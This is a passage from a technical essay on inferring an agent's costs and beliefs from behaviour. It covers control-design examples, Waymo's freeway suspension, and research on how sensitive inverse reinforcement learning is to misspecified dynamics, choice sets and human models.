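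If the margins turn out to be poor, the designer can use a well-known repair, which Lehtomaki and colleagues also describe. The designer sets the filter's assumed disturbances at the actuator far above their real level, so that the filter relies less on its model and more on its sensor. As the assumed level rises, the LQR's margins return. The method works for minimum-phase plants, roughly those that do not start by moving the wrong way. If the disturbances in Doyle's plant enter only through the actuator and q is 1, the system tolerates an actuator 8 per cent too strong at an assumed disturbance level of 1, and one that is six times too strong at a level of a million.

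The designer deliberately overstated the disturbances because doing so made the controller safer. An observer who inferred the designer's beliefs from the filter would wrongly conclude that the designer expected enormous disturbances.

### Weights as tuning knobs

Designers treat the cost in much the same way. Gammelli and colleagues advise making Q and R diagonal and giving larger weights to the states that matter most. No formula determines how much larger, so designers rely on the trial and error that led Kalman to the inverse problem. Lehtomaki and colleagues write that LQG design takes "a fair amount of iteration" and recommend it as a reasonable place to start.

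We may therefore learn little from the final weights about what the designer wanted. Suppose an engineer wants errors in the one-state system to shrink at a rate of 1.5, and adjusts the weights until they do. With a = 0.5 and b = 1, this requires a gain of 2 and a cost ratio q/r of 2. On a second plant, with a = 1, it would require a gain of 2.5 and a cost ratio of 1.25, so the engineer would write down a different cost despite wanting the same behavior.

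An observer who knows the first plant will correctly recover the ratio of 2. If they then use it to predict what the engineer would build for the second plant, they will wrongly expect errors to shrink at a rate of 1.73. The recorded cost is the true cost in the sense that the controller minimises it. But it is reliable for predicting the designer's choices in new situations only if the weights reflect what the designer values, for example because q is the price of wasted product and r is the price of fuel.

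### Dynamics that the model leaves out

So far the designer's model has had the right form and only the wrong numbers. If that were always so, an adaptive controller could correct the numbers while running. By the end of the 1970s, control theorists had proved that several such controllers were stable. The proofs assumed that the designer knew the plant's relative degree, which measures how directly an input affects the output, and an upper limit on the plant's complexity.

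Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, tested what happens when these assumptions are slightly false. The designer's model of their plant was dy/dt = −y + 2u. The simulated plant also contained a fast component, which died away about fifteen times as quickly as the part in the model. The controller was

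u = k_y y + k_r r,

where r is the commanded output, and it adjusted both gains continuously to make the plant behave like a chosen reference model. When Rohrs and colleagues commanded a constant output of 2 and added a small sinusoidal disturbance to the measurements, the output appeared to settle. Meanwhile k_y drifted steadily, and eventually the whole system became unstable.

The drift comes from the rule for adjusting the gains, which changes k_y at a rate proportional to the measured output times the error. The disturbance appears in both, so their product contains the square of a sine wave. That square has a positive average, so it pushes k_y steadily in one direction for as long as the disturbance lasts.

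Setting dy/dt to zero and y to r in the model shows that holding a constant output requires only that k_y + k_r = 0.5. The controller is adjusting two numbers, but a constant command determines only their sum, so the data don't correct changes that leave the sum the same. An observer who tries to infer both a cost and an environment from a single gain has much the same problem.

The designer's model is stable for every negative k_y, so under that model the drift should be harmless. With the fast component included, the plant becomes unstable when k_y falls below about −17. The gain k_y started at −0.65, and the missing component would have caused no trouble if the designer had fixed the gains at their starting values.

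Rohrs and colleagues found that a smaller disturbance only delayed the failure. They concluded that the existing algorithms "cannot be used with confidence in practical designs", because every physical system has unmodelled fast dynamics and disturbances. The problem stayed open for a long time. A later MIT thesis, *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics*, offers a solution for linear plants whose states the controller can measure, using a modified rule for adjusting the gains.

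### Staying within tested conditions

All models leave something out, so engineers also limit the conditions in which their systems operate. According to Lehtomaki and colleagues, a model is typically a reasonable approximation for inputs up to a certain size and rate of change, and may be badly wrong beyond that. They complain that people who supply models rarely state this range, and that systems theory has no rule requiring them to. A careful engineer finds the range by testing, then adds limits on speed, load or temperature to keep the system inside it.

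The system can also check whether its model still applies. The heater's model predicts that a room 2 degrees too warm will be 1.6 degrees too warm after an hour at resting power. If the reading is 1.0, and the thermometer is accurate to a tenth of a degree, something outside the model has happened, such as someone opening a window. The controller can then sound an alarm or switch to a cautious backup. But such checks must monitor the right quantity. In the simulation by Rohrs and colleagues, an alarm on the size of the output error would not have gone off until it was nearly too late, while an alarm on k_y could have gone off early.

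The assumption is harder to justify for self-driving cars. Engineers know the car's steering, brakes and sensors about as well as they know any machine, but they did not design the streets. Gammelli and colleagues use self-driving cars as an example of robots that will inevitably encounter situations that nobody specified in advance.

On ordinary roads the approach works well. Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless taxis, reports that over 271 million driverless miles its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had (Loupia, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, 2026). The company puts the reduction at 82 per cent (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026), which implies about 185 injury crashes instead of roughly 1,025. An independent study found a similar pattern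 over about 50 million miles, with 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*).

Waymo's cars have done much worse in freeway construction zones. The company stopped using freeways in May 2026 after several cars drove into sections closed for construction (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*). It then issued a recall and updated the software to handle closures and construction better (Barmann, 2026, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*). The cars returned to freeways at the end of July.

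The update was not enough. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that cars had repeatedly driven into active work zones, and that a widely shared video showed one trying to pass police who were holding back traffic. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in all five areas where it had offered them, which *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists as the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. The suspension was still in force on 20 November, when *Waymo Has Just Stopped All Freeway Operations In The U.S* (Anderson, 2026) reported on it.

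The crash record is consistent with the ban. A crash rate is an average over all miles driven, and most of those miles do not pass through a closed work zone. A car that enters an empty work zone and drives out again adds nothing to the crash count, even though its model of the road was completely wrong. Waymo's engineers had known about the danger of construction zones since May at the latest and had written software specifically for them, but this did not give them a model of every form a construction zone can take.

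California took the traditional engineering approach of narrowing the conditions in which the cars may operate to those where their record is good, much as a factory puts a fence around a robot.

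## How wrong is the inferred cost when the assumed environment is slightly wrong?

A designer who takes a to be 0.3 when it is really 0.5 builds a controller that costs only 1.3 per cent more to run than the best one. An observer who makes the same mistake fares much worse. Suppose the designer used the correct a = 0.5, with b = 1, and the observer sees a gain of 2. The cost ratio is then

q/r = k² − 2ak/b = 4 − 4a,

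so the true ratio is 2, and an observer who assumes a = 0.3 infers 2.8.

| Assumed a | Inferred q/r | Error in q/r | Extra running cost if a designer makes the same mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (correct) | 2 | none | none |
| 0.4 | 2.4 | 20% | 0.3% |
| 0.3 | 2.8 | 40% | 1.3% |
| 0 | 4 | 100% | 9.4% |

The designer's loss grows roughly with the square of the error in a, while the error in the observer's inferred cost is directly proportional to the error in a, because a mistake in one term of the equation directly changes the cost that the observer solves for.

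The proportional error can also be much larger. If a is 0.95 and the true ratio is 0.2, the best gain is again 2. An observer who assumes 0.90 infers a ratio of 0.4, so an error of about 5 per cent in a gives twice the true ratio. An observer who assumes 1.05 infers a negative ratio, −0.2. With the true a, the formula subtracts 3.8 from 4, and a small error in either number is large compared with the difference of 0.2.

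How much this matters depends on how the observer uses the inferred cost. Someone who only wants to reproduce the controller can keep the wrong a, because a = 0.3 and a ratio of 2.8 give exactly the controller's gain of 2. Someone who later learns the true a and designs a controller for the inferred ratio gets a gain of 2.25, which raises the designer's real cost by only 0.9 per cent. But someone who wants to know how much fuel the designer would burn to avoid a given error will be off by the full 40 per cent.

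### When the reward can take any form

The errors in this example are moderate because the possible costs differ in only one number. Skalse and Abate (2024) study the problem without this restriction in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They use Markov decision processes in which the reward R(s, a, s′) can depend on the current state, the action and the next state.

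The basic concept is the behavioural model, a function that turns a reward into a policy. One example is softmax choice with given transition probabilities, discount factor and noise level. The observer assumes a model f, while the agent follows g. If the agent's true reward is R*, the observer sees the policy g(R*) and looks for a reward R_h that satisfies f(R_h) = g(R*). The observer's model is misspecified if f and g differ, for instance because the observer has the wrong transition probabilities.

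Skalse and Abate call f ε-robust to misspecification with g if it meets four conditions:

1. Whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂), the distance between R₁ and R₂ is at most ε. The observer's answer is then never further than ε from the truth.
2. Whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂), the distance is also at most ε, so the observer would get a good answer if the model were correct.
3. f can produce every policy that g can produce, so the observer never sees behaviour that the model rules out.
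4. f and g are not the same.

The definition needs a way to measure the distance between two rewards, and ordinary Euclidean distance is unsuitable. Multiplying a reward by 1,000 moves it a long way without changing any preference. A very small reward and its negative are close together, yet they rank all policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate therefore use the STARC distance (for "standardised reward comparison"), which takes three steps to calculate:

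1. Collect all the rewards that differ from R only by shaping, or by moving reward between the possible next states without changing the expected reward of any action. Choose the smallest of them.
2. Divide it by its length, which removes the scale.
3. Do the same for the other reward, and take half the Euclidean distance between the two results.

The distance is 0 if both rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. A reward that gives every policy the same value is at a distance of 0.5 from every reward that does not. If the distance between two rewards is small, switching to a policy that scores higher under one can never lose much under the other, but if it is large, some such switch loses a lot.

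The main theorem on dynamics covers every model in which only the expected reward of each action affects the policy, including strictly optimal choice, softmax choice and the maximum-entropy models common in machine learning. If the assumed transition probabilities differ even slightly from the agent's, such a model is not ε-robust for any ε below 0.5, whichever transition probabilities the observer uses to calculate the distance. A second theorem gives the same result for a wrong discount factor. It covers every model in which shaping leaves the policy unchanged, provided that actions affect what happens next. By contrast, a softmax observer with the wrong noise level σ still recovers the correct ranking of policies.

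An example shows how a tiny error in the transition probabilities can matter a lot. A commuter can cross a frozen pond or walk round it. Walking round is worth 0, crossing safely is worth 1, and falling in is worth −70. The commuter believes the ice breaks 2 per cent of the time, so crossing has an expected value of 0.98 − 1.40 = −0.42. With σ = 1, the commuter crosses on 40 per cent of days.

A second commuter with the same beliefs dislikes ponds and gets −0.42 from crossing whether or not the ice holds, so the two behave identically. If both came to believe that the risk was 1 per cent, crossing would be worth 0.29 to the first commuter, who would then cross on 57 per cent of days. It would still be worth −0.42 to the second, whose behaviour would not change. An observer who assumes the wrong risk cannot tell which of them would change. A smaller error has the same effect if the stakes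 are higher. If falling in were worth −7,000, a change of a hundredth of a percentage point in the risk would shift the value of crossing by about as much. The theorem holds because, for any error in the probabilities, some reward has stakes high enough to make the error decisive.

Skalse and Abate illustrate the same point with an agent on a grid. On firm ground, the agent moves exactly where it intends. On slippery ground, trying to step right takes it right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. One reward might give 1 for each of these moves, while another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1 on slippery ground, but on firm ground the second reward penalises going right.

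A small error in the discount factor can have a large effect when part of the reward resembles a loan. Suppose the agent receives 95 now and loses 100 at the next step. With a discount factor of 0.95 the two cancel exactly, so adding this loan to any reward leaves behaviour unchanged. With a discount factor of 0.94 the loan is worth 1, and a loan a hundred times larger is worth 100.

Skalse and Abate (2023) had already proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an observer with the wrong transition probabilities or discount factor is not guaranteed to recover exactly the right optimal policies. Their 2024 theorems show that even nearly correct values do not guarantee similar policies when the reward is unrestricted, although in 2023 they had written that such values "presumably" would give similar policies.

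An observer who has the correct environment can still infer the wrong preferences, because no one observes a policy perfectly. Skalse and Abate prove that, for any continuous behavioural model, an arbitrarily small error in the observed policy can almost completely reverse the inferred preferences. A reward can consist almost entirely of shaping, which doesn't affect preferences, plus a tiny remainder that determines them. Reversing the sign of the remainder reverses every preference but hardly changes the behaviour, since a softmax agent with such weak preferences acts almost at random either way.

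### What the theorems leave open

These are worst-case results, and a single pair of rewards is enough to violate the first condition. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that an observer might still get a nearly correct answer for most rewards, so the theorems do not predict how large the error will be in a typical study. They do show that an observer needs to know more about the reward before a nearly correct environment can guarantee a nearly correct answer.

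Knowing something about the cost in advance can help a great deal. If only one transition carries a reward, the discount factor doesn't affect which policy is optimal, so an error in it is harmless. In the one-state controller, the quadratic form leaves only the ratio q/r unknown, and the error in that ratio is exactly 4 times the error in a. If the observer of the pond knows that a safe crossing is worth 1 but assumes a 1 per cent risk of falling in when the true risk is 2 per cent, the inferred value of falling in is −141 instead of −70. This error is large, but it has a definite size and shrinks as the assumed risk approaches the true one.

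Not every restriction works. Requiring the reward to depend only on the present state and action prevents moving reward between next states but still allows shaping, whose formula also contains the transition probabilities. Limiting the size of rewards does not satisfy the definition either, because the STARC distance ignores scale, so shrinking a troublesome pair of rewards leaves them just as far apart. A restriction also helps only if the agent's true reward satisfies it. Rewards with very high stakes on rare outcomes are realistic, since people's decisions about fires, floods and surgery have this form.

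*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) also cites experiments by Chan and colleagues, who tested many models from behavioural psychology. They found that wrong models can produce large errors in the inferred reward, but that more accurate models reduce these errors.

### When the error stays in proportion

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) had earlier reached a more hopeful conclusion. Its observer knows the form of the reward and estimates the parameters θ by maximum likelihood, choosing the θ that makes the recorded actions most probable. The paper measures the error in the observer's model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio of the true to the assumed probability of the person's actions. The divergence is zero when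 the true and assumed policies agree.

Hong and colleagues also begin with a worst case. For any problem with continuous actions, any assumed model and any set of recorded actions, they construct a person whose policy is as close to the model as one likes, in every state and for every θ, and for whom each recorded action is the most likely one. Yet the squared error in the inferred θ is more than half the largest possible. The construction changes the person's policy only at the exact recorded actions, so steering by 10.0 degrees might be far more likely than steering by 10.1. Hong and colleagues argue that real people are unlikely to behave like this.

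Their positive result excludes such cases with two assumptions. One is that the data determine θ uniquely. The other, called strong log-concavity, concerns how the logarithm of an action's probability changes with θ. Its curve must bend downwards everywhere, at a rate of at least some positive constant c. Roughly, if raising a reward has started to make an action less likely, raising it further cannot make the action more likely again. Under these assumptions,

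expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence,

where the average is over the states that the person visits. A better model of the person therefore comes with a better guarantee, although the bound on the error itself shrinks only with the square root of the divergence.

Hong and colleagues then bound the divergence for a person who has the wrong transition probabilities:

average KL divergence ≤ 2 |A| R_max Δ / (1 − γ)².

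Here |A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest reward, γ is the discount factor and Δ is the largest total difference between the true and assumed probabilities for any state and action. Moving one percentage point of probability from one outcome to another makes Δ equal to 0.02. With five actions, rewards of up to 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the bound is then 20. For comparison, the divergence between a person who always takes the same action and a model that picks one of the five at random is only 1.6. The bound shows that the error approaches zero as Δ does, but it is too loose to guarantee a small error when the assumed probabilities are off by one percentage point.

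Hong and colleagues' experiments were more encouraging than the bound. In three small grid worlds, a simulated person could head for a goal of unknown reward or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1, with lava to avoid on the way. Moves went astray 30 per cent of the time, but the person underestimated this risk and so headed for the goal too often. The error in the inferred reward grew less than proportionally with the divergence. The same was true when the person discounted the future too heavily, and in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, when the simulated player misjudged the engines' power.

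Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a policy to imitate them. The players did not allow properly for gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers then changed the observer's model in steps from near-optimal play to the imitated policy. The error in the inferred reward fell as the model improved, and the useful finding is that it did not jump along the way. A good result at the last step was inevitable, because the model there is identical to the policy it describes.

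Skalse and Abate object to several parts of Hong and colleagues' analysis. The analysis measures the error in θ by Euclidean distance, which can be small between rewards that rank policies very differently. It also assumes a unique best-fitting reward, which most real problems do not have. Skalse and Abate call the strong log-concavity condition "rather opaque", since Hong and colleagues do not establish when to expect it.

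This last objection has some merit. In a one-off softmax choice with rewards proportional to θ, the logarithm of an action's probability is a linear function of θ minus a convex one, so it is concave, as required. In a sequence of choices, an action's value also includes the value of later choices, which is convex in θ and can break the condition. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which the condition fails, and warn that someone who relies on the bound in such a case could make catastrophic errors without knowing it.

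The two groups mostly disagree about which problem is typical. Each experiment by Hong and colleagues had only one unknown number, either the reward at the goal or the position of the landing pad, which rules out shaping and extreme stakes on rare outcomes. Their optimism is justified for an observer who already knows nearly everything about the reward. An observer who fits a large neural network to behaviour faces a problem much closer to the one Skalse and Abate describe.

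### Imitation under the wrong dynamics

The inferred reward need not be correct if an engineer only wants a robot to do a task as well as the person who demonstrated it. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020) analyses this case. An expert demonstrates a task in one environment and a learner has to perform it in another, like a self-driving car that learns from recordings of a different model of car. The learner does not know the expert's dynamics. It sees how often the expert visits each state and looks for the most random policy that matches those frequencies in its own environment.

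Viano and colleagues compare this learner with one whose expert demonstrated in the learner's own environment. They prove that the difference in total reward is at most

γ R_max Δ / (1 − γ)²,

where Δ is now the largest difference between the expert's and the learner's transition probabilities. They also show that the bound is tight, so no better general guarantee of this form is possible. With rewards between −1 and 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and Δ = 0.02, the learner loses at most 1.8 out of a best possible total of 10. With a discount factor of 0.99 the bound is 198. Totals then lie between −100 and 100, so a difference of one percentage point could in principle ruin the learner completely. Small errors in the dynamics accumulate over time, and they matter more to an agent that looks further ahead.

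This linear bound is compatible with Skalse and Abate's theorems because it concerns the learner's performance, not the accuracy of its reward. The learner infers and uses its reward in the same environment, so errors can cancel, just as a wrong value of *a* and a wrong cost ratio together reproduce a gain of 2.

A mismatch between the assumed and true environments can sometimes be detected. If the expert's car can corner faster than the learner's, there may be no policy that matches how often the expert visits each state, and Viano and colleagues give a matrix test for whether one exists. As with Kalman's condition for a gain, failing the test proves that the assumed environment is wrong, but a wrong environment can still pass.

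They also propose a more cautious algorithm, which trains the learner against an opponent that can alter the dynamics by up to a set amount. In their experiments, it was more stable than the standard method when the two environments differed. The engineer still has to choose that amount, which requires some idea of how wrong the dynamics might be.

### Options that the agent did not have

An observer may also be wrong about which options were open to the agent. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because they never noticed the cheaper ones. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both will conclude that they like flashy packaging and high prices.

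Freedman and colleagues simulated such mistakes in four 20-by-20 grid worlds with lava on some squares. A simulated person chose the best route from a limited set. The robot inferred the person's reward from that choice, but assumed a different set of routes. They measured the robot's regret, which is how much worse it performed than it would have with the correct set. They ran 24 trials for each kind of mistake.

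| Could the person choose the best route? | The robot's assumed set | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | omits some real options | 0.04 |
| Yes | includes extra options | −0.04 |
| Yes | does both | −0.001 |
| No | includes extra options | 0.228 |
| No | does both | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most mistakes did not change the robot's behaviour. The large mean in the last row comes from a few trials with very high regret. The worst trial had a regret of 24.7, which accounts for half of that mean.

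In one example, a person had two routes, both long and full of lava, and chose the slightly better one. The robot wrongly assumed that the person had rejected several shorter routes with less lava, so it concluded that they wanted a long walk through as much lava as possible, the opposite of the truth. The driver who wrongly believes that a bridge is closed could mislead an observer in the same way, because the driver's false belief rules out a route that the observer thinks was available.

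Freedman and colleagues also tested a more natural mistake, in which the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal but the robot assumed the person had also considered stopping elsewhere. This mistake produced a regret of 0.666. They suggest having the robot assume more options rather than fewer, since extra options alone usually did less harm than extra and omitted options together. However, they chose most of their option sets at random, so the averages may not apply to the mistakes that people and engineers make.

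### Using the reward in a new environment

Observers often infer a reward in order to predict behaviour after the environment changes. As the example of the moved café showed, this can fail even if they had the original environment exactly right. The shaping formula also gives the size of the error. Suppose the true reward is r, the observer has inferred the shaped reward r_h, and the transition probabilities then change from p to λ. In the new environment, an agent with the reward r_h behaves like an agent with the true reward plus a bonus of

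β Σ h(s′) [p(s′ | s, a) − λ(s′ | s, a)].

If the environment has not changed, the bonus is zero and the predictions are correct. Otherwise, the bonus grows with the size of the change and with h, which the original data did not determine.

Suppose the walker wants to reach the café, but an observer has attributed the same behaviour to a liking for left turns. Flooding now diverts 40 per cent of people who take the left path, and they end up at the car park. Going left is now worth 0.5 × 0.6 × 2 = 0.6 to the walker, who does so 65 per cent of the time. The observer still assumes that a left turn is worth 1 to the walker and predicts 73 per cent. The bonus is the difference between the two values, 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.

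Skalse and Abate showed in their earlier paper that none of the standard behavioural models can guarantee correct predictions for arbitrary new transition probabilities or discount factors, even if the observer's model is correct. Changing where the agent starts is harmless, because shaping does not change the best action in any state.

A mistake about the original environment adds a further error. The observer who wrongly assumed a = 0.3 and inferred a cost ratio of 2.8 predicts the correct gain of 2 on the original plant, so the mistake goes unnoticed there. If the designer builds a controller for a plant with a = −0.5, the observer predicts a gain of 1.25, but the designer chooses 1.

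Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that most methods handle this ambiguity by picking an arbitrary reward from all those that fit and treating it as the truth. They propose keeping the whole set and choosing the action or policy with the smallest worst-case loss. The observer can also use that loss to judge whether the data are good enough for the purpose.

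Suppose the café has moved to the right-hand path, and someone must choose a path for the walker without knowing whether the walker likes coffee or left turns. Either path could lose 1. Tossing a coin is the robust choice because it loses 0.5 on average in both cases, but given that guaranteed loss, it may be better to ask the walker first. The guarantee holds only if the true reward is in the set of candidate rewards, which the observer calculates from the assumed dynamics. If those dynamics are wrong, the set may not contain the true reward.

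### Methods that never write down the dynamics

It might seem that an observer could avoid all these errors by not assuming any transition probabilities. Rawat and Rust call a learning method model-free if it does not require an explicit p(s′ | s, a). To value an action, a method that uses a model calculates

r(s, a) + β Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

A model-free method uses r(s, a) + βV(s′), where s′ is the next state that actually occurred. Over many observations, the average of this expression approaches r(s, a) + β Σ p(s′ | s, a)V(s′), where the sum is over next states and p gives the real transition probabilities.

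A robot needs that when it is learning to act well. But an observer who uses such a method to explain someone else's choices assumes rational expectations, as in guided cost learning.

Suppose the ice on the pond breaks on 1 per cent of crossings, but the commuter believes it breaks on 2 per cent. In a log of 10,000 crossings, about 100 end in the water. A model-free method that is given the value of a safe crossing averages over these outcomes and gets the same −141 as the observer who assumed a 1 per cent risk. A longer log only brings the estimate closer to that wrong value.

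Training in a simulator still assumes a known environment. Rawat and Rust note that most successful recent applications of reinforcement learning use a model of p to simulate outcomes, even when the learning algorithm itself is model-free. An observer who uses such a simulator to explain a person's behaviour attributes the simulator's dynamics to that person.

The model-free observer is also less able to notice the problem. Someone who has written down a risk of 1 per cent can try 2 per cent and see the inferred cost of falling in drop by half, but a model-free method has no such number to change.

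## If the cost is known, can an agent's beliefs about its environment be recovered?

Suppose an observer knows how the commuter at the frozen pond values each outcome: 1 for crossing safely, −70 for falling in and 0 for walking round. The ice really breaks on 1 per cent of crossings, so a commuter with correct beliefs would cross on 57 per cent of days. The log shows only 40 per cent. By the standard of the real ice, the commuter is too timid. But if p is the risk that the commuter believes in, crossing is worth

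(1 − p) − 70p = 1 − 71p.

With σ = 1, a commuter who crosses on 40 per cent of days values crossing at about −0.42, which gives p = 2 per cent. The commuter's behaviour is poor in the real environment but would be sensible if the commuter's beliefs were true. Because the observer has fixed the cost, the observer attributes any remaining mismatch to those beliefs.

The pond is an easy case because it has one unknown and one equation. In the earlier example with 10 states and 3 actions, a known reward still leaves 270 transition probabilities to infer from the 20 numbers in the policy. Even a single fork can be ambiguous. Suppose the observer knows that the walker gets a reward of 2 at the café and 0 at the car park, and sees a left turn on 60 per cent of days. The observer can infer that the walker thinks the left path is about 40 percentage points more likely than the right to lead to the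 café, but the walker may be certain about the right path and doubtful about the left, or the other way round.

An observer can narrow down an agent's beliefs by watching it pursue several known goals, since each new goal adds equations while the beliefs stay the same. In the ten-state example, this would take at least 14 goals. The observer can instead restrict the form the beliefs can take, and most studies do some of both.

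### Known tasks and an unknown internal model

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, developed a method for inferring what a person believes about a machine they are steering. Only the person's choice of actions reflects these beliefs, so the method works from states and actions alone:

1. The person performs several tasks. The observer knows the reward R_i for each task i, and assumes that the person's internal model T is the same in all of them.
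2. In each task, the person chooses by the softmax rule with σ = 1, where Q_i(s, a) is the value of an action.
3. The values must satisfy the Bellman equation under the internal model: Q_i(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) [R_i(s, a, s′) + γV_i(s′)]. Here V_i(s′) is the smoothed maximum of the action values in s′.
4. A computer adjusts T and all the Q_i together to make the recorded actions as probable as possible, with a penalty for violating the equation in step 3.

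With only one task, the method can produce a useless answer. If a person is trying to reach a target, anything they do is consistent with believing that every action leads straight to it. Using several targets rules this out. Reddy and colleagues also tried to solve the problem by assuming that the person knows which moves are possible but may be wrong about which button makes each move.

The first tests of the method used simulated users, whose beliefs the researchers could set. One user moved around a grid of 49 squares with scrambled controls, so that pressing "left" might move it down. Each square served in turn as the target, which gave up to 49 tasks with 1,000 demonstrations each. The recovered beliefs became more accurate as the number of tasks grew. Beliefs were easier to recover when the controls were scrambled in the same way everywhere than when the scrambling varied from square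 to square. The second remedy helped when the scrambling was the same everywhere and had mixed effects when it varied.

Another simulated user had a false belief about physics. The arrow keys accelerated an object, but the user thought they set its velocity directly, without inertia. The object swung back and forth around its targets or left the area. The dynamics were linear, with eight unknown parameters, and the method correctly found that the user expected no velocity to carry over from one step to the next.

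A recovered internal model can help an observer infer an agent's unknown goals. In the grid world, standard inverse reinforcement learning assumed that the user with scrambled beliefs understood the controls, and it failed to learn the user's reward. When Reddy and colleagues gave the same algorithm the recovered beliefs instead, it learned accurate rewards.

### Twelve people and a lunar lander

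Nobody knows a real person's true internal model. Reddy and colleagues asked twelve people to play Lunar Lander, the game that Hong and colleagues also used, with nine landing sites as the known tasks. The players crashed often, as if they underestimated gravity. To restrict the form of the internal model, the researchers drew 100 random settings of the game's seven physical parameters and estimated how much weight to give each as a description of what the players expected. Game speed mattered far more than the other six parameters, and the players' actions fitted a slower game than the real one.

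The researchers then used this result to help the players. When a player pressed a key, the software worked out what the player expected to happen next under the slower physics, then chose the engine command that would come closest to it under the real physics. Players landed successfully much more often and crashed much less often (F(1,11) = 110 and 126, p below 0.0001 for both). The craft's average speed fell by 30 per cent, and players' actions rose from 18 to 84 a minute. On a scale from 1 to 7, players' agreement that their intended actions were carried out rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

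This is good evidence that the recovered model is useful, but weaker evidence that the players believed it. Someone who understands the physics perfectly but reacts slowly would also play as if the game were slower, and slowing the craft would help them too. Reddy and colleagues raise a related possibility, that people know the real dynamics but plan with a simplified version because the full calculation is too hard. Which explanation is right makes no difference to the assistance software, but it matters to a flying instructor, because a physics lesson can correct a false belief but will not make a student react faster.

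### What tennis servers seem to expect

The reward in tennis is easier to defend than the points in a computer game. *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2024) studies where top professionals choose to serve and takes the known reward to be winning the service game, a run of points in which the same player serves. The server can aim to the receiver's left, to the right or at the body. The state includes the score, whether this is a first or second serve, and the directions of the last two first serves, which makes 298 states.

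The environment consists of the probability that the serve lands in and the probability that the server then wins the rally, for every state and serve direction. Without restrictions, there would be 1,788 probabilities to estimate, but a typical pair of players had only 100 to 200 recorded service games. Anderson and colleagues therefore used a formula with 32 parameters. They also assumed that the probabilities stay the same across games, and that hidden influences on a choice follow the extreme value distribution and are independent from serve to serve. With the reward known, these restrictions make the beliefs identifiable.

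Anderson and colleagues estimated the 32 parameters twice. They first used the outcomes of the serves to estimate what really happened. They then also required the server's choice of directions to be close to the best available, so the second estimate described what the server seemed to believe. Because this estimate still had to fit the outcomes, it probably understates how far the server's beliefs were from reality.

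For most of the ten elite pairings studied in detail, the inferred beliefs were much too pessimistic. Rafael Nadal won 79 per cent of his service games against Roger Federer, but the beliefs that best explained his serving implied he would win only 64 per cent.

The researchers then changed the assumed objective. When they assumed that Nadal was trying to win each point without thinking about the rest of the game, his inferred beliefs implied that he would win 81 per cent of his service games, close to the real figure. In a third version, they assumed that servers thought only about the current serve and ignored the second chance that follows a fault. On a standard criterion that balances fit against complexity, the point objective scored best for four pairings, the single-serve objective for three, the game objective for one, and a purely descriptive model with no objective for the other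 two.

A server who knows the correct probabilities wins the service game almost as often by trying to win each point as by trying to win the game. The difference is at most one percentage point in all ten pairings. Yet the choice between these objectives changed Nadal's inferred expectation by 17 percentage points. Under the game objective, the model allowed very little random variation, so it could explain a server who mixed directions only by inferring that they all looked about equally good to him. As with costs inferred from a slightly wrong environment, an error that barely affects performance can greatly change what the observer infers.

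Anderson and colleagues conclude that servers choose well given what they believe, but misjudge their own and their opponents' strengths. They calculate that Nadal, serving to Novak Djokovic, could have raised his chance of winning a service game from 71 to about 92 per cent by choosing the best direction every time. They find significant gains for all 99 combinations of server, receiver and court surface they tested.

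There are other explanations for at least part of this gap. A reviewer objected that players know things the data do not record, such as how tired or injured they are. The researchers reply that their strategies would still win more games on average without that information. This is a fair defence of the claim that servers could do better, but a weaker defence of the claim about their beliefs. If a server avoids one direction because of a sore shoulder, the model will attribute the choice to a belief that serves in that direction work badly. The calculated gains also assume that the receiver does not adapt, which is why Anderson and colleagues advise players against adopting the strategies. A server who mixes directions to stay unpredictable for the rest of the match has a goal beyond winning the current game.

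### Giving an agent goals to choose between

An observer can learn much more by setting an agent's goals than by only watching it. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent is good enough at a wide enough range of goals, its policy contains an approximate model of the real environment. The paper also gives an algorithm for extracting that model.

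The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, in which the agent can get from any state to any other, the transition probabilities never change and the agent sees the full state. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, and its depth is the number of sub-goals. A goal can also offer a choice between two sequences. The agent must be competent, meaning that for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. It does not need to have consistent preferences or plan in any particular way.

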